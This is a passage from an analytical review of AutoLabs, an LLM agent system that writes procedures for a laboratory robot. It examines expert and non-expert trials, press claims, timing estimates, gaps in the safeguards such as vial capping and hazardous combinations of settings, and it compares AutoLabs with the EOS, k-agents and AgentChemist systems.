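However, the team does not report what the non-experts were asked or what they answered, and there are other possible explanations. The automated tests already handled Experiment 1 well, so a person's answers could easily make the result worse, with little room to improve it. Real answers may also make a conversation longer, and the team had seen agents forget their instructions in long conversations.

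Chance may also have affected the results, since there were only three non-expert procedures per experiment. If one of the three was written as though the diluted ethylene carbonate were pure and the other two had no errors, the average nRMSE would be 0.13, compared with 0.04 if the same mistake occurred in one of ten automated runs.

The result is therefore weak evidence that beginners should let AutoLabs make decisions without asking them. It better supports letting users answer "I don't know" and having the agents ask only about things the user is likely to know. The system prompt includes an instruction to ask whether a transfer between plates is "uniform" or "discrete" when the agents are unsure, but a chemist who can say how long "overnight" should be may not know the answer to that.

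### The expert's account of each experiment

Job's task was to get the most accurate procedure possible. In most experiments, both the F1 score and the nRMSE were better than in the other two modes. Panapitiya and colleagues also summarise Job's impressions of each session, which convey the experience of working with AutoLabs better than the scores do.

**Experiment 1 (calibration samples).** Job found the system's performance flawless and did not have to intervene.

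**Experiment 2 (electrolytes).** The agents calculated the contents of the vials accurately. They combined the steps for other chemicals when asked, but did not add all the lithium hexafluorophosphate in one step, even after Job asked repeatedly. This salt is the only one that the chemist wants in two amounts, 20 mg and 50 mg, so the agents may have kept a separate step for each. The extra step would not harm the electrolytes.

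In Experiment 3, an imine synthesis, the agents arranged the 48 vials correctly on the first attempt but left density out of their calculations. They noted the omission in their output table, and after Job intervened, they recalculated every volume. Job thought a non-expert might have missed the note.

Ignoring density would have been a serious oversight. Each vial with 1-iodobutane needs 138 mg of it, which takes up about 85 µL because the liquid is dense. An agent that treated 1 mg as 1 µL would add 138 µL, or 62% too much. It would add 11% too little 1-chlorobutane, which is less dense than water. The chemist would then unknowingly compare reactants at different doses.

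In Experiment 4, an esterification on two plates, the agents asked which starting materials were solid or liquid and how Job preferred to do the calculations. The prompt requires the solid ingredient to go in first. The agents did not do this initially, but corrected the order after one request. Job praised the accuracy of the amounts.

**Experiment 5 (timed esterification).** Job thought the agents' initial plan for the vial timers was excellent, but the agents then added a delay that made the timers ineffective. They removed it when Job asked. They also often left out mixing and did not cool the heated plate at the end.

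With timers, the robot removes each vial from the heated plate when that vial's time is up, whereas a delay applies to the whole plate. If the agents added a 150-minute delay before moving the vials back from the heated plate, every vial would spend at least 150 minutes at 80 °C, and the experiment could not compare the intended heating times.

### What the expert missed

Job did not notice some of the mistakes in the final procedures:

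- In Experiment 3, the stirring commands were missing.
- In Experiment 4, some capping and stirring settings were not on the correct plate.
- In Experiment 5, a command to set the stirring speed to zero was wrong, and there was a superfluous delay.

Panapitiya and colleagues give two accounts of Experiment 5 that are hard to reconcile. In the discussion of the scores, they list the superfluous delay among the errors Job overlooked, but in the case study they write that Job had the harmful delay removed. There may have been two delays, or the accounts may describe different versions of the procedure. Rock-Torcivia combines the two accounts, reporting that the expert missed a delay that disabled the timed experiment, but the case study suggests that Job caught at least that one.

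A harmful delay would lower the F1 score about as much as a harmless extra step. In an otherwise perfect procedure, one superfluous delay in Experiment 5 would lower the score from 1 to 0.97, and one extra addition of lithium hexafluorophosphate in Experiment 2 would lower it to 0.96.

The missing stirring step in Experiment 3 is perhaps the most revealing error. The request never mentions stirring. Job had designed the experiment, knew the robot well and was looking for mistakes, but still did not notice the missing step. A chemist new to the robot would be even less likely to notice it.

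The team suggests that experts can easily miss such details when they are concentrating on the chemicals. A missing step is also harder to spot than a wrong one because there is nothing on the screen to check. AutoLabs could make omissions visible by showing a short table for each plate, with rows for capping, stirring, heating, waiting and cooling. An empty row would prompt the user to decide whether the step is needed.

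The team instead concludes more broadly that people should guide the overall strategy while AutoLabs handles the details, but Job's sessions suggest almost the opposite. AutoLabs was often good at laying out the vials and, once corrected, at calculating the amounts. Its remaining errors were mostly in details such as stirring and capping, and if the trial used the recommended configuration, those errors had already passed the self-checks.

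### How much depends on the request

In the automated tests, the agents often left out cooling when the chemist didn't ask for it, and omitted or misjudged the delay when the request said only "overnight". They handled vortexing somewhat better. When the request mentioned it without a speed, they usually included the step but often chose a different speed from the reference. They seem better at filling in a missing number than at adding an operation the request never mentions.

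A missing cooling step counts the same toward the share of missing settings in Experiments 3 and 5, but its consequences differ. In Experiment 5, the robot moves the vials off the heated plate when their time is up, so the omission leaves an empty plate hot, which is inconvenient for the next user but does not affect the samples. In Experiment 3, the vials stay on the plate, and the reactions could continue at 60 °C until someone intervenes.

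Panapitiya and colleagues expect these errors to become much less common when a person works with the agents. Job's sessions only partly support this. The agents still cooled and stirred inconsistently in Experiment 3, and in Experiment 5 they failed to cool the plate even with an expert taking part.

Job concluded that AutoLabs's reliability depends heavily on how complete and detailed the user's request is. For Experiment 3, one more sentence in the request would have covered most of what the agents tended to leave out: "Stir at 700 revolutions per minute, keep at 60 °C for 480 minutes, then cool to 25 °C and stop stirring."

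The sentence is easy to write for someone who knows that the robot needs each of these instructions, but AutoLabs is supposed to help people who don't know this. If they have to learn it before they can write a reliable request, AutoLabs saves them the programming but not all of the training.

Job suggested giving the agents the laboratory's standard operating procedures, which explain how to use an instrument. When the team gave them procedures from similar past experiments, the scores for settings in Experiment 3 barely changed. Standard procedures might work better because they can state a rule directly, such as always cooling a heated plate at the end of a run, so the agents wouldn't have to infer it from past examples.

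### The press release and the paper

PNNL's claim of success "in every instance" holds only if success means producing steps that the robot's software can use, whether or not the procedure is correct. The procedures from Job's sessions did all load. But the team's own paper describes uncorrected errors in three of Job's five experiments, and there were many more in the automated tests.

The trials do not support PNNL's comparison with a well-trained scientist either. Job worked with AutoLabs, so the results measure the two together.

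The team toned down the preprint's claims for the journal but kept one broad claim, that AutoLabs achieves its results while "substantially lowering the barrier" to automated experiments. This may well be true, but people who face that barrier did not take part in the trials.

The same problem affects Job's statement in the announcement that human experts can use AutoLabs to learn Big Kahuna quickly. Job already knew the robot, and the team does not report whether the other three learned to use it. One could test the claim by having new users set up an experiment after a few weeks with AutoLabs and comparing them with people who had the usual training.

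### Weeks of set-up and 5 to 10 times more experiments

PNNL says that the work between scientist and engineer can take weeks and that AutoLabs translates goals "quickly", but the journal paper has no measurement of either. The team counted tokens and visits to each agent. It did not report how many minutes a conversation took, how many messages a user sent or how long Job would have needed without AutoLabs.

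The 5-to-10-fold increase in experiments concerns the robot, which could already run large numbers of samples without AutoLabs. Burge, Reynaud and Jaume (2021) report that the robot can screen more than 300 formulations a day on 96-well plates. Their paper, *Comparison of manual versus automated protein formulation development workflow*, is an application note from the robot's maker and the French drug company LFB. They programmed the robot with Library Studio, the same software Noh and colleagues used.

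The note also suggests why set-up can take so long. Burge and colleagues wanted to move a manual stability test for protein drugs, in which a device rotated the samples at 35 revolutions per minute, to the robot. They replaced the rotation with vortexing and adjusted the speed to produce similar agitation, settling on 400 revolutions per minute. The shaking test still did not clearly separate better formulations from worse ones, and the team reported that they had not optimised it.

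Deciding what counts as equivalent treatment on a different machine takes chemical judgment and sometimes trial runs. AutoLabs can write a vortexing step in seconds, but a person would still have to check whether the speed suits the samples. If the weeks PNNL cites include much of this work, faster translation will save only part of that time.

The saving also depends on how often a scientist repeats the procedure. Let *s* be the present set-up time in days, *a* the set-up time with AutoLabs, *r* the time for one batch and *n* the number of batches. If set-up happens only once and the batches follow one another directly, then

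share of total time saved = (*s* − *a*) / (*s* + *n* × *r*)

Suppose AutoLabs cuts set-up from two weeks to one day, and a batch takes 27 hours, as in Noh and colleagues' solvent study. The 218 measurements in that study would fill about six batches of 40.

| Batches | Total without AutoLabs (days) | Total with AutoLabs (days) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1 | 2.1 | 86% |
| 6 | 20.8 | 7.8 | 63% |
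| 20 | 36.5 | 23.5 | 36% |

AutoLabs could therefore be very useful for short studies if set-up takes two weeks and AutoLabs removes most of that time, but both figures are assumptions. Some of the present delay may be spent waiting for an engineer to be free, and a person still has to approve each procedure before the robot runs it. If Job has to give that approval, a chemist may finish a conversation with AutoLabs in an hour and then wait several days for the check.

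As of early December 2026, PNNL appears not to have published how many scientists use AutoLabs or how much time it saves them. Rock-Torcivia's article of July 29, 2026, adds comments from Panapitiya but no new users or timings, and PNNL's project page describes only the system's purpose. In an August 5 release about the ARCADIA platform, PNNL makes the general claim that language models can now program precise robot movements in minutes, but the release does not mention AutoLabs.

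### What a fair timing study would need

A fair study would recruit chemists who did not work on AutoLabs and have experiments they want to run. For each experiment, one chemist would use AutoLabs and another with similar experience would work through an engineer as usual. Random assignment would keep the easier requests from all falling in one group. The study should also include trained engineers working with and without AutoLabs, because the system might save them time even if beginners still need help.

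Timing should start when the chemist first describes the experiment and stop when the robot completes a correct run. Stopping when AutoLabs produces a file would leave out the time people spend finding and fixing mistakes. The researchers should record the chemist's working hours, the engineer's working hours and the waiting time separately, since AutoLabs could reduce one and increase another.

Trials could also measure how demanding users found the work. *ORGANA* (2024), which describes another AI assistant for chemistry robots, presents a lower workload for chemists as one of the assistant's benefits. A chemist might prefer spending an extra half-hour describing an experiment in English to learning Library Studio.

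An engineer who doesn't know which procedures came from AutoLabs should judge whether each one would work. This avoids penalising a sensible procedure for differing from a single reference, and it treats a missing stirring step as seriously as it deserves. Measuring only speed would be misleading, because a set-up mistake can ruin an entire batch. With 27-hour batches, a tool that made a spoiled batch 20 percentage points more likely would waste an average of 5.4 hours of robot time per batch, as well as the chemicals. To be worthwhile, it would have to save engineers time worth more than those losses.

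As a much simpler start, the PNNL team could publish how long each of the 20 trial conversations lasted and how many corrections Job made. This would give at least a first estimate of the time people spend using AutoLabs. The logs probably contain the message times, since Panapitiya and colleagues list comprehensive logging among AutoLabs's safeguards.

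## Runs on the robot and the safeguards before them

AutoLabs's hardware files loaded reliably for four of the five test experiments, but the team reports running only the two easiest on the robot. Panapitiya and colleagues give no measurements of what ended up in the vials. They list several safeguards that should keep a bad procedure from reaching the robot. Most depend on a language model following instructions or on a person noticing a mistake.

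### Loading, simulation and physical runs

In a section that they added for the journal version, the team describes tests at three levels:

| Level | What the team tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loading | Files sampled from the final version of AutoLabs | Experiments 1 to 4 always loaded; Experiment 5 had occasional problems |
| Loading | The five procedures from Job's sessions | All loaded |
| Simulation | All five experiments | All ran |
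| Physical run | Experiments 1 and 2 | Both ran |

Loading a file shows that the instrument software can read it. The team based its code on files from earlier runs, so the code may handle common layouts better than rare ones. The team attributes the problems with Experiment 5 to its use of several plates. A more likely cause is something only Experiment 5 has, such as vial timers or moving whole vials to a heated plate and back, because Experiment 4 also uses two plates and its files always loaded.

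A file that fails to load does little harm, because the robot never starts. The team doesn't say how many files it loaded, though, which makes the success rate of 100% hard to interpret. If *n* randomly chosen files all load, the highest failure rate that is still plausible (at 95% confidence) is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 10 files this is 26%, and after 100 files it is 3%.

In simulation mode, the software works through a procedure without moving the robot's arms. Panapitiya and colleagues write that this "does confirm the validity of the procedure", but it can't have caught every error. Job's final procedures lacked stirring in Experiment 3 and had capping settings on the wrong plate in Experiment 4. The team probably simulated those same procedures, without the software reporting either error. The software may check that every vial and position exists, but the team doesn't say which problems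 it can detect.

The paper *Risks of AI scientists* compares this gap to the one between code that is syntactically correct and code that runs correctly. An AI system can likewise follow all the correct steps of a synthesis and still produce a toxic gas.

The physical runs tested more of the system, but only on mixing and preparing solutions. Neither experiment involved a chemical reaction, a second plate or a vial timer.

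The paper doesn't report any attempt to run three of the five experiments on the robot. Rock-Torcivia writes that the robot "was able to fully execute two of the five experiments", which could suggest that it failed at the other three. PNNL's announcement doesn't distinguish the two from the other three, so a reader could easily assume that the robot carried out all five.

Even for the two physical runs, success seems to mean only that the robot completed the steps. The team could check the calibration samples fairly easily by weighing each vial before and after every addition, then running the samples through the instrument they are meant to calibrate. If the readings did not rise steadily with the intended amount of naphthalene, the doses or the measurements would be wrong.

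Weighing would reveal much less about the electrolytes, because the diluted additive and the pure solvent have almost the same density. A vial with too little additive would weigh about the same as a correct one, so the team would need a chemical analysis to rule out GPT-4o's mistake of treating the diluted additive as pure.

A sensible next step for Experiments 3 to 5 would be a run with water in place of the chemicals. This would test whether the robot moves the right vials at the right times, without risking a spill of ammonia or sulfuric acid. The team could then run the real reactions and measure their yields.

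### What enforces each safeguard

Four of the five test experiments involve heating, and the chemist doesn't mention caps in any of those four. Whether the vials are capped during heating therefore depends on AutoLabs and the people who check its work.

The 48 vials in Experiment 3, the imine synthesis, together hold 0.384 moles of ammonia. That is about 6.5 g, or roughly 9 litres as a gas at room temperature. Without caps, much of it would escape during a night at 60 °C. This would make the experiment useless, and the gas could be dangerous if the robot's enclosure didn't contain it.

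In the journal version, Panapitiya and colleagues list six safeguards: self-checks, calculation functions, questions about ambiguous details, validation against the robot's constraints, review by the user, and logs. The list makes them look equally firm, but they differ in what enforces them:

| Safeguard | What enforces it | Would it catch missing caps? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt | The agent's compliance | No, though the rule on caps should prevent the mistake |
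| Questions to the user | An agent's decision to ask | Only if the agent asks about caps |
| Guided checks | Review by a language model | Perhaps, but no check covers capping |
| Unguided checks | Review by o3-mini | Possibly, since the reviewer sees the rule |
| Calculation functions | Code, with some inputs from a language model | No, they only calculate amounts |
| Writing of the hardware file | Mostly code | No |
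| Approval before the run | A person | Only if the person notices |
| Logs | Code | Only after the run |

The prompt's rules include the main physical limits. Panapitiya and colleagues tell the agents to keep heating between 25 and 180 °C, stirring at or below 700 revolutions per minute and vortexing at or below 1,000. They also tell the agents that vials "should be capped before heating".

The team gives two inconsistent accounts of how AutoLabs enforces these limits. In the introduction to the journal version, they write that the system validates all outputs against hardware constraints, "preventing unsafe or unsupported commands". But they also acknowledge that it relies on written instructions, which don't guarantee compliance, and has no checks in code or formal schemas (machine-readable definitions of what a valid command may contain). The second account is probably more accurate, because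 it is more specific and fits the rest of the paper.

Another team has seen agents depart from their instructions while using real equipment. *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* describes agents operating a microscope that scans surfaces with a fine probe. The team called these deviations "sleepwalking" and also found that small changes in the format of an instruction affected performance. A rule that works in one version of a prompt may therefore work less well after an edit elsewhere.

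The team does not report how often AutoLabs's agents broke the capping rule. Their separate check of settings doesn't include caps. But missing capping steps were among the recurring errors, and Job overlooked a capping error in Experiment 4. It isn't clear whether that error would have left vials open during heating or only affected the diluted samples on the second plate.

### A capping check in ordinary code

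A program could enforce the capping rule, because AutoLabs already writes its steps in a fixed format that lists every vial. The program would go through the steps in order and do the following:

1. Record every vial as open at the start.
2. Update the record whenever a step caps or uncaps a vial.
3. When the robot moves a vial to another plate, move its record too.
4. Reject the procedure if an open vial is on a plate when the plate heats up, or moves to a plate that is already hot.

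The third step is important for Experiment 5. In the reference procedure, the robot caps the vials on Plate 1, sets Plate 2 to heat and then moves the vials to Plate 2. No capping step takes place on Plate 2, so a simpler rule that required capping on each plate before heating it would reject this correct procedure.

Code could also catch one of the more serious errors in the amounts, in which an agent mistakes the diluted ethylene carbonate for the pure chemical and calculates doses of 1 to 5 µL. PNNL's flyer on its battery robots lists 10 µL as the smallest volume they handle. If the same minimum applies to this Big Kahuna, a check for doses below it would flag every vial that should contain the additive.

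Checking the written steps cannot confirm that the robot put the caps on. A camera might help, and researchers are testing whether AI models that interpret images can recognise laboratory hazards, for example in *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026). This is hard for such models. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a test of hazard recognition and safe planning for laboratory robots, notes that hazards are often hard to see, as with transparent glassware. Checking for a cap in a known position should be easier than looking for every possible hazard, and may not need a language model.

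### Limits in the robot's own software

The instrument software may reject some dangerous settings even if AutoLabs doesn't. According to Unchained Labs' *Big Kahuna Biologics Brochure* (2018), a program called Automation Studio runs the experiments that users design in Library Studio. Neither the brochure nor the AutoLabs paper explains whether either program would block a command to heat a plate to 200 °C, or to heat one with open vials.

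The PNNL team could spend an afternoon loading deliberately faulty files in simulation mode to find out which rules AutoLabs can safely leave to the robot's software and which it needs to enforce itself. One file might exceed the temperature limit, another the stirring limit, and a third might leave out the caps.

A fixed temperature limit would still be a rough safeguard. Unchained Labs' *4 heat cool stir station spec sheet* (2021) lists a range of −55 to 13 °C with one chiller model and −18 to 180 °C with another. It also notes that a vial's operating temperature depends on the vial and the solution. To set a suitable limit, the software would need information about the chiller, the vial and the solution.

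The same company has built more checks into a newer product, Stuntman, which uses Anthropic's Claude models to turn plain-language requests into experiment designs. According to Unchained Labs' *Stuntman FAQs*, the software checks each design against a schema, the connected hardware and the available resources before a run. If a design fails validation, the user can correct it.

The company calls Stuntman's AI "generally very accurate" but gives no figures. The checks it describes test whether the equipment can run a design, which doesn't necessarily mean the chemistry is safe. Human approval is also optional in some Stuntman workflows, where a script analyses the results and starts the next set of experiments automatically. The PNNL team, by contrast, requires a person to verify each AutoLabs procedure.

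### Settings that are safe singly but dangerous together

Suppose a chemist asks AutoLabs to heat the calibration samples from Experiment 1 to 180 °C. The request meets the prompt's rules: the temperature is within the limit, the vials are capped, as required before heating, and they are only half full. But the samples contain methanol, whose vapour pressure at 180 °C is about 25 times atmospheric pressure, and an ordinary capped glass vial could burst. The capping rule would prevent an accident with ammonia at 60 °C, but it makes heating methanol to 180 °C more dangerous.

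Gilad Kusne and Austin McDannald of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warn of this general problem in a paper on future automated laboratories. They note that experimental settings that are safe individually can be hazardous in combination, Gaulin reports in *Multi-Agent AI Could Coordinate Future Autonomous Materials Labs*. This makes safety especially hard to judge in exploratory research, where nobody may have tried the combination before.

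*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) suggests that some language models are poor at recognising such combinations. Iqbal gave five models 60 scenarios with readings from safety sensors. When a single reading exceeded its limit, the models scored between 0.975 and 1. When several readings were high but each was below its limit, Iqbal found that the models consistently gave no precautionary warning. Their scores for these scenarios ranged from 0 to 0.208 on one measure and from 0 to 0.592 on another.

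The study is relevant to AutoLabs because one of the five models was GPT-4o. However, reading sensors is a different task from reviewing a chemical procedure, and none of the five was among the strongest models of late 2026. The results also depend on Iqbal's judgement of when a warning is appropriate, and some laboratories might reasonably do nothing while every reading is below its limit.

Broader tests of laboratory safety are closer to AutoLabs's work. In *LabSafety Bench*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) warn that an "illusion of understanding" may lead researchers to trust language models too much. The later version of their study, *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs*, uses 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios to test whether models can identify hazards, assess risks and predict the consequences of an action. The researchers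 conclude that current models "remain far from meeting the reliability needed for safe laboratory operation".

Newer models may do better, but these results are a reason not to rely on a self-check to detect dangerous chemistry. Also, none of AutoLabs's seven guided checks looks for chemical hazards, although a reviewer might notice a hazard while checking whether a solvent suits a reaction.

The NIST researchers consider it risky to let language models control equipment directly, partly because the models can produce inaccurate outputs and are hard to interpret. They suggest using the models to communicate with people, while more interpretable AI systems based on physics control the instruments within safe limits. AutoLabs limits the models' direct control by leaving the hardware file mostly to ordinary code. But that code passes on whatever temperature the agents choose, so it doesn't provide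 the safe limits the researchers suggest.

They also recommend testing AI systems in a simulated laboratory, or on limited equipment, before letting them control expensive or hazardous machines. In its August release, PNNL describes work on virtual versions of its robotic laboratories. A virtual Big Kahuna that tracked each vial's contents, temperature and pressure could detect the methanol problem, which a simulation of the robot's steps alone would probably miss.

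### No reported test with dangerous requests

All five test experiments are legitimate requests from a chemist who knows what to ask for. Panapitiya and colleagues report no tests in which a user asks for something dangerous, by mistake or on purpose. Their published system prompt contains no instructions to check for hazardous combinations of chemicals or to refuse any kind of request. The underlying models may refuse some requests because of their training, but the paper provides no evidence of whether they do so in AutoLabs.

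Honest mistakes are probably the more common risk in a laboratory with trained staff. A chemist might type 160 °C instead of 60 °C, or ask for two chemicals that release gas when mixed in a capped vial. The agents are supposed to confirm their understanding with the user, but the user can easily approve a confirmation that repeats the wrong temperature.

Rock-Torcivia quotes Panapitiya as saying the team is developing feedback mechanisms to "continuously refine and introduce new guardrails over time". The team could test the current safeguards by removing the capping step from the reference procedures for the four heated experiments and counting how often each safeguard catches the omission. The team could also give AutoLabs requests with hazards that chemists have identified in advance, and record whether it warns the user, asks a question, changes the procedure or simply complies.

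Both tests should also include safe procedures. A system that warned about every heated vial would catch all the dangerous ones, but users would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

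## Evidence from other AI systems that run laboratory equipment

AutoLabs is one of many systems that use language models to plan work for laboratory machines. Other teams have run theirs on physical equipment for hours at a time and used the results to decide what to do next. None of the teams below compared as many designs as PNNL did or scored individual steps as closely, but their results help show which of the AutoLabs findings apply more widely.

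### Coscientist, CLAIRify and ORGANA

Coscientist and CLAIRify both appeared in 2023. *From Generalist to Specialist* (2024), a survey of language models in chemistry, describes Coscientist as a system based on GPT-4 that designs, plans and performs experiments. Its developers tested it on six tasks. Its planner breaks a synthesis into parts, looks up the hardware's documentation and sends commands to liquid handlers or to cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote users. In one task, according to *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026), it optimised cross-coupling reactions, which join two carbon-based fragments.

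CLAIRify had a narrower purpose, closer to that of AutoLabs. It translated descriptions of experiments into a specialised programming language for which few examples existed. The main concern was producing programs that followed the language's grammar and stayed within the laboratory's limits.

ORGANA extended CLAIRify with cameras and support for several robots. Its developers demonstrated it on physical tasks, including solubility screening and electrochemical measurements.

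These projects showed that a language model could turn a written request into a working experiment. Later systems provide better evidence of how often the instructions are right and whether the experiment produces a correct result.

### Writing protocols for simulated laboratories

Angelopoulos and colleagues at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill built an agent for the Experiment Orchestration System (EOS), software that coordinates the instruments in an automated laboratory. A scientist describes an experiment in English, and the agent writes a protocol as a graph that shows which tasks must finish before others can start. The scientist can edit the graph by hand or ask the agent to change it.

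The EOS agent receives machine-readable descriptions of the available devices and tasks. After it writes a protocol, ordinary code checks that the devices exist, that no task depends on itself, and that settings such as volumes are within their limits. The code returns all the errors at once, and the agent corrects them and tries again. AutoLabs has no such check. The EOS agent also needs the user's approval before it changes anything in the laboratory.

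The team's main test used a virtual laboratory that mixes coloured liquids. They gave the agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same request 35 times, and 33 of the protocols needed no changes. The agent had no failures on three further requests, each tried ten times, which brought its total success rate to 97%. All four requests concerned colour mixing, so the result reflects consistency on a narrow task, much as AutoLabs's ten runs of each experiment do.

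One of the two failures came from a missing line in the Python code that chooses the next colours to try. In the other, the protocol mixed colours without first fetching a beaker. The automatic check missed the first because it doesn't cover Python, and the second presumably because each task was valid by itself. The reported averages imply that the check sent back an error in only two of the 35 trials. On a longer protocol for purifying drugs by crystallisation, it sent back an average of one error per trial. Checks in code would therefore probably help AutoLabs most with its more complex experiments, but they would need rules about the order of the steps as well as their format.

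The 97% is a stricter score than AutoLabs's F1, because one wrong task makes the whole protocol a failure. An imine synthesis that lacked only the step to start the stirrer would have an F1 of 0.97 but would count as incorrect under the EOS team's rule. AutoLabs's agents probably left out stirring and cooling in nearly every run of that experiment, so its success rate there could be close to zero by the EOS rule. The EOS requests were also easier, because they required no conversions between moles and microlitres.

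The team then tested the agent on descriptions of two existing chemistry platforms, without running either one. For the first, the agent wrote correct protocols for calibration and solubility screening from short, one-sentence requests. Its first attempt at the crystallisation campaign had 15 tasks in a sensible order but aimed only for a high yield, whereas the original also aimed for purity and the removal of impurities. It also varied the shaking speed, which the original kept constant.

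For the second platform, the team added irrelevant equipment, such as a centrifuge and a pH meter, and asked the agent to weigh a vial. The agent ignored the extra equipment in all ten trials, and the team counted every protocol as correct. But in discussing errors, they write that the agent assumed the balance did not need zeroing. If this happened in the ten trials, the 100% success rate overstates the agent's performance, since a balance that isn't zeroed can make every weight wrong.

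Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that most of the EOS agent's errors came from making assumptions instead of asking. When they gave it a tool for asking the user questions with suggested answers, it asked which goals the crystallisation campaign should have. The AutoLabs agents also did worst on details that the request left out, such as cooling and the length of a night. Of the AutoLabs findings, this one has the clearest support from another system, and it is more convincing because the EOS agent ran on much newer models.

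The EOS team also estimated how much work the agent saves. Building the crystallisation protocol by hand would take at least 3,800 clicks and keystrokes, compared with 140 with the agent. For weighing a vial, the numbers were 750 and 84. These are calculated minimums for a user who makes no mistakes, and they leave out the time to check the result. The agent took about three minutes to write a colour-mixing protocol, at a cost of $0.50, and about seven minutes to write the crystallisation protocol, at a cost of $1.10. PNNL has published no comparable figures for AutoLabs.

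### Using results to choose the next step in a quantum laboratory

The EOS agent can start a series of experiments, but a separate optimiser chooses the settings for each one. *Automating quantum computing laboratory experiments with an agent-based AI framework* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes k-agents, a system in which language models also interpret the results and decide what to do next. The team, based mainly at Oxford and Toronto, used it to operate a quantum processor.

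The processor stores information in qubits, tiny superconducting circuits that scientists control with microwave pulses. The pulses need careful calibration, and the right settings drift, so scientists spend much of their time running measurements, looking at plots and adjusting settings.

The system carries out this work in a loop:

1. An execution agent divides a written procedure into stages. Each stage has one instruction and a rule for choosing the next stage.
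2. Translation agents, each of which knows one type of experiment or procedure, propose code for the instruction.
3. The execution agent selects a proposal and runs the code.
4. Inspection agents examine the resulting plots and report whether the experiment worked.
5. The execution agent uses the report and the rule to repeat the stage, go back or move on.

To avoid consulting every translation agent each time, the system converts the instruction into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for sample instructions that each agent should be able to handle. An agent's relevance score is

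*S* = max (**e** · **e**ᵢ)

where **e** is the vector for the new instruction and the **e**ᵢ are the vectors for the samples. Only the relevant agents respond, and each first considers whether the instruction really fits its experiment.

Cao and colleagues tested the translation on 80 instructions from eight types of experiment. The best model reached 97% accuracy, higher than it achieved with standard retrieval, which puts descriptions of the available experiments directly in the prompt. AutoLabs's retrieval of past procedures helped one configuration and seemed to harm another. Cao and colleagues' result suggests that AutoLabs could improve this retrieval by having an agent first judge whether a past procedure really resembles the new request, and discard it if not.

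GPT-4o was the best model in the quantum study, but it made large errors in AutoLabs's chemical amounts. These results are compatible because the quantum task, choosing the right experiment from a known set, takes little arithmetic. The PNNL team calls reasoning "non-negotiable" for quantitative accuracy, but the quantum results are a reason not to extend that claim to every kind of laboratory instruction.

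The team then ran the system on three neighbouring qubits of a 16-qubit processor. They deliberately made one qubit's settings slightly wrong and had the agents recalibrate it. One measurement recorded too few oscillations to determine the qubit's frequency, so the agents repeated it over a longer time. The remaining steps succeeded.

In the hardest test, the agents looked for pulse settings that would make two qubits interact. They could run up to 100 experiments at no more than 20 frequencies. After three hours they had found a working combination, at 4,726 MHz. The team compared the search with an interaction map from an overnight scan, which the agents had not seen. Finally, the agents used the calibrated qubits to prepare and measure an entangled state of three qubits, in which the qubits' measurement results are linked.

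The scientists supplied much of the knowledge behind these results. They wrote the calibration procedure, explained how to recognise a good plot and gave rules of thumb for the search, such as reducing the pulse's amplitude after a failure. Cao and colleagues compare the effort with preparing manuals for a new PhD student. The language models cost less than $5 for the three-hour search. They were slower than people at inspecting plots but faster at writing code, so the team judged the overall efficiency to be about the same.

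The k-agents design also addresses a problem the PNNL team saw in AutoLabs, where the model could forget its instructions during a long conversation. The execution agent needs only the current stage, the latest report and the rule for what comes next, so the text it reads does not keep growing. The three-hour search shows that this approach can work, but the k-agents team did not run the same search with a single agent, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

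A failed experiment on the quantum processor wastes little, and the system can try again. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true elsewhere. On Big Kahuna, a failed batch can use up chemicals and more than a day of robot time, so AutoLabs's instructions need to be right before the run starts.

### Titration and weighing with AgentChemist

*AgentChemist* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheeled robot with two arms that works with chemicals, uses ordinary laboratory equipment and adjusts its actions during an experiment. It has cameras on its wrists and front, and microphones in its grippers.

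A planning agent divides the user's request into stages. Other agents monitor the camera images and pH readings, move the arms, detect falling drops by sound and write a report. For titration, which involves adding a base to an acid in small amounts while tracking the pH, the robot squeezes a rubber-topped pipette and waits after each drop until the pH is steady. A calibration converts the gripper's movement into volume, at about 0.047 mL per drop.

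The longest run lasted 7 hours 49 minutes without human intervention. The robot added 95 mL of sodium hydroxide to 25 mL of maleic acid, at roughly one drop every 14 seconds. Maleic acid can release two hydrogen ions, and the team used the titration curve to calculate a p*K*ₐ for each, which measures how readily the acid releases it. The results were 1.91 and 6.23, compared with published values of 1.92 and 6.23. Three parallel runs gave 1.97 and 6.13.

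The agreement for the first value is less impressive than it looks. Wei and colleagues used the textbook rule that p*K*ₐ equals the pH halfway to the first endpoint. The rule assumes that the acid releases few hydrogen ions on its own, which is not true of maleic acid at this concentration. The full formula is

*K*ₐ = [H⁺] × ([Na⁺] + [H⁺]) / (*C* − [Na⁺] − [H⁺])

where *C* is the total concentration of the acid in all its forms. At the halfway point, *C* was about 0.0665 moles per litre and the sodium concentration about 0.0335. A pH of 1.91 means a hydrogen ion concentration of 0.0123. These figures give a p*K*ₐ of about 1.6, which would make the acid more than twice as strong as it is. With the published p*K*ₐ, the pH at this point should have been about 2.1. An error of about 0.2 in the pH and an unsuitable formula seem to have cancelled out.

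The rule works well for the second value, so the robot measured a real quantity. The robot also found the endpoint for hydrochloric acid within 1.2% of the expected volume. In another test, it used a colour change to measure the calcium in a solution and got a concentration 3.2% too low. The endpoint came after only 2.5 mL, so a single drop changes that result by almost 2%.

The weighing results are weaker. The robot had to weigh out table salt, for example 2.50 g, with an error of no more than 0.12 g. The average error in ten trials was 0.096 g. Two trials exceeded the limit, with errors of 0.13 and 0.15 g, but Wei and colleagues counted all ten as successes. The success rate under their own limit was 80%, below the 95% they were aiming for. The average error is nearly five times the 20 mg of salt in many of AutoLabs's electrolyte vials. A general-purpose robot arm can use many kinds of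 equipment, but a specialised machine like Big Kahuna is much better for small doses of powder.

The team also replaced the models behind the agents, which allows a rough comparison with AutoLabs:

| Models | Tasks completed | Average pH deviation | Problems correctly detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 series | 96% | 0.11 | 94% |
| Older Qwen2 series | 92% | 0.15 | 89% |
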